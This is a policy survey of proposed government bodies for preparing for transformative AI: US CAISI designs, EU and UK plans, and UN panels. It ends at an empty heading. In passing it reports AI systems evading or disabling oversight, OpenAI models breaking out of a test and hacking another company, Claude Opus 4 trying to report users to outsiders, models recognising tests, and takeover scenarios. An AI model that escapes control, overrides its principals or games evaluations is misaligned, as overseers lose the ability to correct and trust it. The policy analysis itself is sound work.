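# Preparing governments for transformative AI: proposed national bodies and international working groups

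## What governments would be preparing for

Government preparedness for advanced AI is the branch of AI policy concerned with what states should have in place before AI systems match or exceed people at most cognitive work. It deals with events that have not happened yet and may never happen in the form anyone expects, unlike ordinary AI regulation, which mostly covers products already on sale, such as hiring software or medical devices. Policy researchers have proposed government units, international agencies and working groups to do this work, and several governments have set up bodies that do part of it.

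### The terms

"Transformative AI" is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects, so a system can qualify without resembling a human mind, and a highly capable system that nobody uses does not qualify. Economists disagree widely about whether such effects are near. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, cites the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years. Others it cites expect growth well above 10 per cent a year over the same period.

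"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is defined by what AI can do. Negele and colleagues define it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. OpenAI's definition covers most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour. Google DeepMind prefers to define levels of AGI, and another group of researchers sets the bar at the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. Negele and colleagues group the milestones behind these definitions into four: AI that matches humans at AI research, at science generally, at all cognitive work, and at all work, including physical work. They think AI might reach them in roughly that order. If so, someone who treats the first milestone as AGI could announce it years before someone who waits for the last.

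This dispute is already under way. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's current model, Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". The dispute also affects planning, because a government that cares about the first milestone has to watch a handful of laboratories, while one that cares about the third has to watch the labour market.

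"Frontier AI", the easiest of the terms to define, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The models that qualify change every few months, so a law that relies on the term needs a measurable stand-in, often the number of calculations used to train a model.

"Loss of control" is the term that bears most directly on emergency planning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Other definitions are much broader. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence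 for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

Under the last definition, a government would be logging cases all the time, perhaps including some of the AI incidents of 2026, while under the first it would be waiting for a catastrophe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrow definition to reserve emergency measures for catastrophic cases, and its framework depends on the distinction between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible". That seems the right place to draw the line, because an emergency service can help when recovery is extremely costly, but if recovery is impossible, only what people did beforehand can help.

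Loss of control can be active, where a system evades or disables oversight, or passive, where people hand over decisions until nobody can meaningfully check them. Emergency plans are better suited to the active kind, because they depend on somebody declaring an emergency, and a slow handover may never have a clear point at which to do so.

### Five jobs for a preparedness body

A national preparedness body is a government unit responsible for foreseeing, planning for and responding to severe risks from advanced AI. Proposals tend to give it five jobs, all of which appear among the options in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The Federation drew these options from a roundtable in the US Capitol with about 80 officials and experts, and offered them for discussion without claiming that the participants endorsed them.

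- Tracking progress. The Federation suggests "signposts" tied to what AI can do, such as the ability to automate research and development, in place of academic test scores.
- Testing models. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.
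- Planning for emergencies. Officials would rehearse a loss-of-control incident in a wargame and write contingency plans.
- Responding to incidents. The Federation proposes a coordination hub modelled in part on the US National Counterterrorism Center, to bring intelligence, operational planning and policy analysis together across agencies.
- Dealing with other governments. One possibility that Negele and colleagues raise is hardware that would let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement despite mutual distrust.

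### What each kind of body can compel

An international working group is a standing group of officials or experts from several countries. It cannot compel anyone, so its members choose what to share, and its plans take effect only where governments adopt them.

An AI safety institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, has staff who can test frontier models, but it usually has no legal power over developers, so it tests what they agree to provide. A regulator has powers set by statute. The EU AI Office, for example, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can demand information from developers. The European Commission can fine developers that break the rules, although the Code of Practice that helps companies show compliance is voluntary.

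A treaty agency has powers only over states that have accepted them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) enter a country's nuclear sites because its government signed an agreement that lets them in.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had unusually deep access, but the terms let Anthropic redact non-public information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. A company has an ordinary commercial reason to insist on such terms, but a government that relied on them would be acting on conclusions without being able to inspect the evidence behind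 them. This is the main practical argument for giving at least one public body the power to demand documents.

### How capable AI is in December 2026

In mathematics, AI is decades ahead of expectations. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize class. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem in September 2026. Todd (2026) uses this case in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* to show how badly forecasters misjudged the pace of progress.

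The research group Epoch AI gave leading models office tasks from its own week, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up with newer models, found that none of the six tested met the standard for an employee. One small organisation's tasks are a thin sample of the economy, but they include work that is hard to grade, which benchmarks tend to leave out. Developers also sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks.

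METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains in the skills that AI research needs, and growing difficulty in measuring them. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, reports that this length doubles every four months, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave an average of seven months since 2019. Over a year, task length would grow eightfold at the faster rate and a little over threefold at the slower one. Yet when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind the recent gains, works best where a computer can check the answer.

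AGI has probably not arrived by Negele and colleagues' definition, but AI development may be speeding up. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### How far the forecasts differ

That finding moved the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario "AI 2027". In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. A year earlier, Negele and colleagues called AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or possibly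 sooner, but declined to say that it was likely on any particular timeline.

The AI Futures Project's second milestone is harder to reach than AGI as Negele and colleagues define it, yet the forecasters still expect it earlier, so different definitions cannot explain this gap. Some of it comes from a year of news, since Negele and colleagues stopped collecting literature in November 2025. The rest depends on how much weight one gives METR's estimate.

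Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the increase is due to AI. They calculate from this that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold, which had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. Their extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement among these extrapolations is less impressive than it looks, because much of the input comes from a single company and some of it is self-reported.

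The group's forecasts have also changed considerably. In January 2026 it expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s, according to the Irish Examiner article *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, expected an AI that makes human software engineers dispensable in mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Views outside the group vary even more. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to the METR study ranging from that of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, to those of many outright sceptics.

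Recent forecasting results are some evidence for the earlier dates. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. Researchers also predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders predicted slightly faster progress. The results are weaker evidence for early upheaval, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

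### Why the spread matters for institutions

Suppose a new agency needs three years to get from a first bill to a competent staff with access to the companies' models. If work begins in January 2027, the agency will be ready in January 2030. That is in time for the window in the RAND Europe study, but the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will outperform every expert by January 2028, two years earlier. If AI does advance that quickly, a government could rely only on bodies that already exist or that it can assemble in months.

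The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early risks ineffective or harmful policy, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduces a RAND newsletter, Mitre and Predd add that the threshold to AGI may be unknowable even as companies cross it. They conclude that government should plan regardless of the date. Participants at the Federation's roundtable favoured "no-regrets" steps, meaning steps worth taking on any timeline.

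This reasoning is convincing for cheap measures such as exercises, reporting channels, a few dozen technical staff, or the quick preparedness report that Negele and colleagues want from the European Commission. It is less convincing for a treaty agency, which takes years of diplomacy to create and could have outdated rules by the time it starts work, because the technology will have changed. The short forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, which governments might decide to do.

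### Kinds of evidence

No government has yet dealt with the arrival of AGI, so people who argue about these bodies rely on several kinds of indirect evidence.

- Design arguments explain what a body should do and which powers it needs. No one has run the body in question, so they cannot show that it would work.
- Theories of cooperation explain when rival states keep agreements, but the answer depends on the costs and benefits that the theorist assumes.
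- Historical cases such as the IAEA involve real institutions under real pressure. There are few of them, and uranium is much harder to copy than software.
- Crisis exercises reveal gaps in plans and in the chain of command. The organisers choose the emergency, and the players know that nobody will die.
- Forecasts and surveys record what people expect or want. Even specialists have missed by decades, as with the Millennium problem.
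- Tests of models measure capability directly, yet results before release often fail to predict behaviour in use, and models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests.
- The record of existing bodies shows what governments will actually fund and staff. Most of these bodies are only a few years old, and none has faced the emergency that justifies it.
- Real incidents are the only direct evidence of how officials respond, but they are few, and much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies involved.

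## Proposals for national preparedness bodies

The most detailed proposals come from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. They are all based on the concern that the people most likely to notice a dangerous model work for the company that built it, so the government may find out late or never. The proposals differ on how a warning should reach officials and what those officials could do next.

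### An office for AI emergencies

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early proposal. It describes three hypothetical emergencies for the US government: an AI system escapes control while automating AI research, a foreign state steals a model's weights, and a publicly released model helps people make biological weapons. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and there is no practical way to take a copy back.) For each emergency, the paper traces three necessary steps: someone in government receives the information, someone recognises it as a threat and passes it to senior officials, and those officials act in time.

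They found weak points at every step. An executive order then in force required developers to report the results of safety tests, but not alarming discoveries that researchers made outside formal tests. A junior official who heard about such a discovery might not know whom to tell. A senior official might not see why a model that excels at AI research threatens national security, because it sounds like a commercial success. In the loss-of-control scenario, some employees are worried but do not know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously.

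Wasil and colleagues want officials to look for warning signs by regularly interviewing researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, about what the newest models can do and how much they speed up research. Auditors would work inside companies whose models matter for national security, attending meetings and seeing sensitive information, much as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. At least one government hotline, which could be new or an existing one such as the FBI's, would have staff trained to recognise an AI emergency. An AI emergency preparedness office would forecast dangerous capabilities, write plans, coordinate agencies and alert the President. It would be based on the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which the United States created after COVID-19.

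The proposal does not specify a home department, headcount or budget for the office, and it is vague about the office's powers. Wasil and colleagues say the government should halt development and secure the model weights in the first 48 hours of a loss-of-control emergency, but they leave the question of which legal authorities this would require to later work.

### Three plans for one institute

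Most later American proposals build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI safety institute. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had an annual budget of about $10 million in mid-2025. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written by a policy fellow for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much larger "CAISI+". *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a design for the institute that would test OpenAI's own models.

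| | Federation of American Scientists | CNAS | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | $59.2 million | No figure |
| Line to the top | Director advises the President and National Security Council directly | Working group led by two White House offices | Director reports to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet-level official |
| Testing before release | Voluntary for now | Voluntary, with a compulsory scheme in reserve | Compulsory for the most capable models, once CAISI has the capacity |
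| Power to stop a release | None yet; the White House would study which powers are missing | Only under the reserve scheme | Ruled out |

CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff and separate directorates for testing models, responding to emergencies and researching AI reliability. Its director could put warnings into the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. The plan also requires a secure computing site, cut off from outside networks, where staff could examine a model's weights. The site could be small, with 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. It would be hard to protect from hostile states, and according to the memo, CAISI+ could not safely hold weights without adequate protection. The memo's target for full capacity was early 2027, but OpenAI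 was still urging Congress to make CAISI permanent and fund it in June 2026, so that date has presumably slipped.

CNAS gives more detail on the government structures around the institute, including a working group under the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. The group is modelled on the Cyber Response Group, which meets regularly, not only in a crisis. It would list in advance the legal powers available for each kind of AI emergency and report to Congress every quarter. CNAS also acknowledges that government salaries make recruitment difficult. The best-paid post in NIST's AI evaluation budget for 2025 paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity for similar work. One remedy would be to borrow experts through federally funded research centres, which can hire outside the usual government arrangements.

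OpenAI would be subject to the rules proposed in its blueprint. Some would burden the company: annual outside audits, enforceable penalties, and regular assessments by CAISI-certified experts of how far AI is speeding up AI development inside the company. Others would benefit it. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks. Government agencies could not use models that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, which favours companies that already work with CAISI, as OpenAI does. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

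The deadline rule is reasonable because a small office should not be able to hold up an industry by being slow. But it also gives developers a reason to be content with an underfunded CAISI, since a model can proceed if the institute misses the deadline. A more interventionist rule-maker might have required the model to wait until the institute clears it.

### Separating analysts from builders

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over AGI development and runs it as a single project. The paper takes no position on whether that is likely or wise. Its main proposal for preparedness is an Intelligence and Scenario Planning Division, perhaps inside the Department of Defense, which would track rivals' progress and write detailed plans for crises. The crises include an American pause on safety grounds, a threat of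 war, Chinese AGI, stolen weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power.

The division would be strictly separate from the teams building AGI, because builders have a motive to exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster and taking more risk. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven the incautious development of the atomic bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse sees a similar pattern in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and commentators declared a "Sputnik moment". Later analysis suggested that simple extrapolation would have predicted the model's performance.

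Separating intelligence from development also seems sound when private firms do the developing. A government that learns about Chinese AI mainly from American developers is relying on firms that may benefit if it is alarmed. Separation does not remove every bias, though, because an intelligence office's job is to find threats, which also gives it a reason to see them.

### Britain, the European Union and Canada

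The debate in Britain is more about the powers the government lacks than about a new office. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, examined the country's readiness for AI security incidents. Whittaker quotes its finding in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relies heavily on voluntary commitments from companies. According to TIME, the think tank wants officials to be able to compel companies to share information and, in an emergency, to restrict public access to their models.

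In February 2026, when asked how the UK government coordinates preparation for loss of control of AI, the minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to research by the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Such research helps with detection but gives no one the authority to act. After OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked another company in 2026, a parliamentarian writing for PoliticsHome urged the House of Lords to take up a "kill-switch" amendment to the UK's cyber security bill.

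The leading European proposal, from Negele and colleagues, is for the President of the European Commission to request an AGI Preparedness Report, modeled on Mario Draghi's report on EU competitiveness. The lead author would need technical credibility and the highest political standing. A small expert team would have about six months to write the report, and the lead author would present it to the national leaders in the European Council. It would cover how Europe can gain economically from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can support international stability.

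Such a report could compel nobody, but Negele and colleagues choose it because European responsibilities are so scattered. AI programmes sit in several Commission departments, while defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure remain largely national matters. An EU agency created now would lack authority over much of an emergency, so it makes some sense to decide first who should do what. The weakness is that the team would presumably disband once the report was finished, leaving nobody on duty.

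In *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (2025), Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, proposes a permanent AGI task force chaired by the prime minister and including key ministers, opposition leaders and provincial premiers. The paper compares this to the response to COVID-19, when leaders put other business aside. A prime minister can settle disputes between departments that an office in Commerce cannot, but has far less time to read test results, so the task force would still need a technical body to keep it informed.

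### New agency or existing one

The main argument for building on CAISI is that it would be faster than creating a new agency. CAISI already has agreements with leading developers, and its evaluations have earned it credibility with industry. A new agency would need to hire people, obtain security clearances and gain the companies' trust before running its first test. Even expanding CAISI would take more than 18 months on the Federation of American Scientists' schedule.

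A preparedness body placed in an existing institution would also inherit that institution's problems. NIST's offices are reportedly crumbling, and a standards institute does not normally handle emergencies. The aviation history that CNAS recounts gives some support to creating a new agency instead. Before the Federal Aviation Administration opened in 1958, several agencies and the military shared oversight of flying, with conflicting priorities and weak enforcement. CNAS nevertheless prefers a hub plus a committee, and cautions that aircraft are more specialised than AI and fail in more obvious ways.

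Paddy McGuinness, a former British deputy national security adviser, told the UK Parliament in evidence on resilience in general that government departments hold the statutory powers, so a central body must either take those powers or work through the departments. He also warned against concentrating everything in one place. This matters for AI because an attack by an AI system might hit hospitals, banks and the power grid in the same week, and no AI agency will run all three. A small central unit that detects, checks and warns, with departments responsible for acting, looks more practical than one agency that tries to do everything. Staffing the unit soon matters more than whether it is a new body or part of an existing one.

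### Security service or civilian body

No purely civilian body could do all the testing. Finding out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires classified data and people cleared to see it. In the United States, many of these people and much of the data are in the Department of Energy. Monitoring Chinese data centres is work for intelligence agencies.

Intelligence agencies, however, are not designed to share information. CNAS notes that the 9/11 Commission found the government already had the intelligence it needed to anticipate the attacks, but that it was spread across agencies. Companies might also hesitate to show a model's weaknesses to officials whose colleagues could exploit them.

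Hastings-Woodhouse proposes dividing the work between an intelligence division, which could sit in the Defense Department, and a civilian board of technical experts, which would decide whether it is safe to train or use a model. The precedent is the Interim Committee of 1945, a civilian group that advised the President on nuclear energy during the Manhattan Project. Its four physicists were advisers with no binding say, a mistake that Hastings-Woodhouse wants to avoid by making experts full members. CAISI+ is a milder version of the same division, with civilian testers in Commerce and a direct line to the National Security Council. This milder version seems the better fit for a government that does not build AGI itself.

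### Advice or power to compel

A national preparedness body might have the power to demand documents, test a model before release, restrict public access to it, or stop its development. The power to demand documents interferes least with a company's business, and a government could grant it without the others.

The disagreement is about whether developers will keep sharing information voluntarily when doing so could harm them. CNAS gives reasons to doubt that they will. Anthropic drew criticism after disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders. Later tests found similar behaviour in competitors' models, but the disclosure had made Anthropic look worse than rivals that stayed silent. Another developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results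 might expose it to liability or regulation.

CNAS concludes that officials should keep the voluntary system but prepare a compulsory one in case it fails. One possible legal basis is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the President subpoena information from industry for national defence. The government carried out 17 industrial assessments under this provision between 2018 and 2024. President Biden also used the act to require AI developers to report to the government, and critics objected that it was never meant for peacetime regulation. President Trump ended that requirement, and the act's main authorities lapsed in September 2025 and had not been renewed by November.

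A government needs the power to demand information from AI companies before voluntary sharing fails, even if officials hardly ever use it. If it depends on companies for its information, it may have no way of knowing that they have stopped telling it important things. By the time the failure is obvious, a new rule could take two or three years by the normal route. The case for a standing power to halt development is weaker, because a mistaken order would do much more damage than a mistaken request for documents.

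*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, arguing that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate containment if necessary. To investigate the cause, the agency could demand documents, extensive access to the model's outputs and some access to its internals.

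### One warning, two designs

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds on a Friday evening that a new prompting method gets a model already on sale to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Under the company's own policy, that ability crosses an unacceptable threshold. The engineer's manager thinks the result is a fluke and wants to look at it next week.

The first design is advisory and combines CAISI+, as the Federation of American Scientists describes it, with the hotline with trained operators from Wasil and colleagues. It doesn't require the manager to tell the government, so the engineer has to call the hotline and risk losing their job. The hotline operator recognises the danger and passes the report to CAISI+, whose evaluators ask the company for access, including to a version of the model without its safeguards. If the company agrees, they might reproduce the result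 over the weekend. The director then warns the National Security Council, and the President's advisers decide what to do. They can immediately ask the company to withdraw the model, but they need an applicable law to order it, and the Federation's plan only starts a study of which laws might apply.

The warning can stall if an engineer is afraid to pass it on, if the company refuses access, or if the White House has to wait while lawyers look for legal authority to act. Good relations between CAISI+ and the company would remove most of these obstacles. Most companies would probably cooperate if the warning concerned a pathogen, but they might be slower to do so if it concerned a profitable capability whose danger is harder to explain, such as automated AI research.

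Under the compulsory regime in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, the company itself must report. The agency receives the notice within a day, checks the result using access that the company must grant, and coordinates containment. As long as the company admits that there is something to report, the system does not rely on the engineer having the courage to come forward.

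That condition is the weak point because the 24 hours run from the discovery of an incident, and a manager who calls the finding a fluke can say that nobody has discovered one yet. The company also writes the national security case, so it has an incentive to make vague claims, which are harder to weaken. An agency would need to reject badly written cases at the start. It would also benefit from its own hotline. The two designs complement each other here, since a duty on companies works better when employees can report a breach.

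If the model is unreleased and only the company's own researchers use it, there may be no national security case for the engineer's finding to weaken, because the company only has to write one before releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's blueprint similarly asks for incident reports about deployed models, although its periodic assessments would cover internal use. This gap is serious because the loss-of-control emergency that Wasil and colleagues describe begins with an unreleased model inside a company.

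Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a government-run project, any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger can stop a training run at once, through a single designated colleague. The colleague stays away from the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The staff member must justify the halt to the internal compliance and risk teams within an hour, and if nobody settles the matter sooner, the board decides whether to resume. The run therefore stops while people check the warning, whereas in the other designs the model keeps running. The drawbacks are false alarms and perhaps sabotage, which Hastings-Woodhouse tries to limit by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. A private company could adopt the same rule voluntarily, though a halt would set it back against competitors.

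### Objections and replies

Concern about duplication is reasonable in Washington, where NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Department of Energy and several sector regulators already work on AI risks. CNAS answers that CAISI would complement their specialist knowledge, and that someone has to coordinate the work. That answer is fair but incomplete, because the proposed designs can also duplicate one another. A government that adopted both the Federation's direct line to the President and CNAS's working group would have two official channels for the same warning. It would have to say which one leads, which is why Wasil and colleagues ask for a written division of responsibilities before any emergency.

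Capture by industry is harder to prevent. An institute that relies on companies to grant access voluntarily has to stay on good terms with the companies it judges. It also competes with them for a small group of recruits, and OpenAI proposes that AI researchers serve temporary tours of duty in government. The proposals include partial safeguards. Protected whistleblowers would give officials a source of information that company management does not control. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review CAISI+ after three years. Hastings-Woodhouse would draw board members from independent research organisations. None of this helps much if companies can withdraw access when they dislike the results, so the best protection is probably a legal right to information.

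Giving governments more information means more secrecy, because test results can reveal how to misuse a model and companies will ask officials to protect trade secrets. CNAS proposes unclassified versions of the quarterly reports to Congress, and OpenAI would require developers to publish the findings of CAISI's evaluations and how the developers responded. Redaction could still remove the most useful parts of these documents, as happened when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence. A committee of legislators with clearance to read the full text would be a better check than a public summary alone, though the public would have to trust legislators who could not explain their conclusions.

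The worry about concentrated power grows with the powers a proposal would grant. Someone who can shut down a rival's model, or who controls the only AGI project, could use that position for political ends. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to questions of technical safety, requires a supermajority for its most consequential decisions, and has the planning division prepare for an internal coup. Hastings-Woodhouse also admits that safety and strategy overlap in practice, and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside the paper's scope, which is a large omission in a plan for a government monopoly on AGI.

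This problem is less serious for the more modest designs. In all three American plans, CAISI would mainly test and advise, and OpenAI argues that several independent evaluators are safer than a single gatekeeper. The problem also exists under current arrangements, because a handful of companies already hold the most capable models. In one scenario described by Wasil and colleagues, a developer's leaders use such a model to overpower the US government, and an office that could only run a telephone line would do little to stop them.

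## Proposals for international agencies and working groups

A national preparedness body has no authority over a laboratory in another country, yet people anywhere can use that laboratory's model once it is online, or copy it once its weights leak. Proposals for international bodies are meant to address this problem. They range in strength from panels that write reports to a treaty organisation that would be the only legal developer of advanced AI. Who votes, who pays and what happens to a government that breaks the rules matter more when states have to give up more authority.

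*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of institution that recur in later proposals: a commission that builds scientific consensus, a joint project for safety research, a partnership that spreads access to AI, and an organisation that sets standards and perhaps checks compliance. The paper, written by a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, acknowledges the weaknesses of each.

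### Panels and working groups

A scientific panel gathers evidence and leaves the decisions to governments. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where member states nominate experts and approve the key documents line by line. Any changes must be consistent with the scientists' underlying report. The procedure is laborious, but governments that have approved every line of the documents cannot easily dismiss them later.

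AI lacks the body of research that the IPCC can draw on for the climate. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors from 66 countries, who drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023, which would have left governments more room to push a commission's findings toward conclusions they liked. Ho and colleagues doubt that a commission with broad political representation could reach a real consensus, and suggest that smaller, less official panels might keep up better with the technology.

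*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023, including one by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis for several complementary reports with different contributors. Under their proposal, a UN panel would cover benefits as well as risks, to interest as many countries as possible, while the International AI Safety Report would keep focusing on the dangers of advanced systems. This division makes sense because a panel that answers to nearly 200 governments will rarely be the first to report a new danger. In 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI. Researchers at Oxford proposed the same year that the panel have an expert committee and four working groups.

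A working group of officials can exchange confidential test results and draft emergency plans, which a scientific panel cannot do. AI safety institutes already cooperate this way, and the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, an institute may get deep access and security clearance only for models built in its own country, so the others have to decide whether to trust its results. Any later treaty that relies on testing will need countries to agree on test methods.

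### Forums that could become agencies

Some proposals start with discussion and add powers later. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concludes that an organisation with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce decisions would suit AI best. But it recommends starting with a forum, because states will not delegate so much authority until they agree on what the organisation is for, who belongs to it and what it should regulate.

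The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence reached a similar position in 2024. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, it considered an international AI agency but decided against recommending one for the time being. Aware of how hard large international institutions are to build, it preferred a network of existing bodies with light UN support. It added that governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. This position is reasonable as long as somebody is responsible for saying when that point has come. Otherwise, a government that opposes an agency can always reply that the risks are not serious enough yet.

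The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, wants the UN to prepare for AGI in particular. It proposes an observatory to follow progress towards AGI, an international certification system, a framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI. The observatory and the study could begin quickly, since neither would bind any government.

In a framework convention, states first agree on a treaty that sets broad aims and institutions, then negotiate specific duties in separate protocols, as they did on climate change after the UN convention of the 1990s. This lets governments join before they agree on the details, but they may never reach that agreement. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, therefore propose listing the likely protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one.

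The most elaborate UN-centred plan is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work for the conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The plan proposes that the General Assembly mandate a new platform, built on the UN's digital technology office, to coordinate work now divided among UN bodies such as UNESCO, which deals with ethics, and the International Telecommunication Union, which deals with technical standards.

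Under this plan, the seriousness of a risk would determine who discusses it. Technical experts would handle routine risks, professional organisations would join when a risk concerned their sector, and national representatives or even heads of government would meet about risks to whole societies. The UN's scientific panel would help sort the risks. Over time, international conventions could add duties for member states, with regular reviews of compliance and binding arbitration. Poorer countries would have lighter duties and could draw on AI development funds set up through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks.

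The plan also includes emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments, halting the use of a model and freezing financial flows. A mandate from nearly every government would make these powers more legitimate, but they would still not be easy to use, because the laboratories are in a handful of countries whose governments would have to carry out the orders.

### Shared research and shared access

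A joint laboratory would need money from states more than it would need authority. Ho and colleagues compare their proposed AI Safety Project to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Leading researchers would work together to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. They would have plenty of computing power and access to companies' models under negotiated agreements.

Companies have good reasons to refuse that access, because a visiting researcher might copy a model's weights or learn how to build a rival model. Some research needs less access. Outsiders can design tests using the ordinary paid interface, and those who study a model's inner workings can often use an older model. The project would also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, where they may do more good, though joint appointments would reduce this loss.

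The Frontier AI Collaborative, another of the four institutions, would buy or develop AI for countries that the market serves badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for low-income countries. It could also use access as an incentive, for instance by offering its systems only to states that accept safety rules. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would do much for countries short of infrastructure and trained people. Another problem is that a model powerful enough to attract members may be too dangerous to distribute widely.

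### Certifying countries

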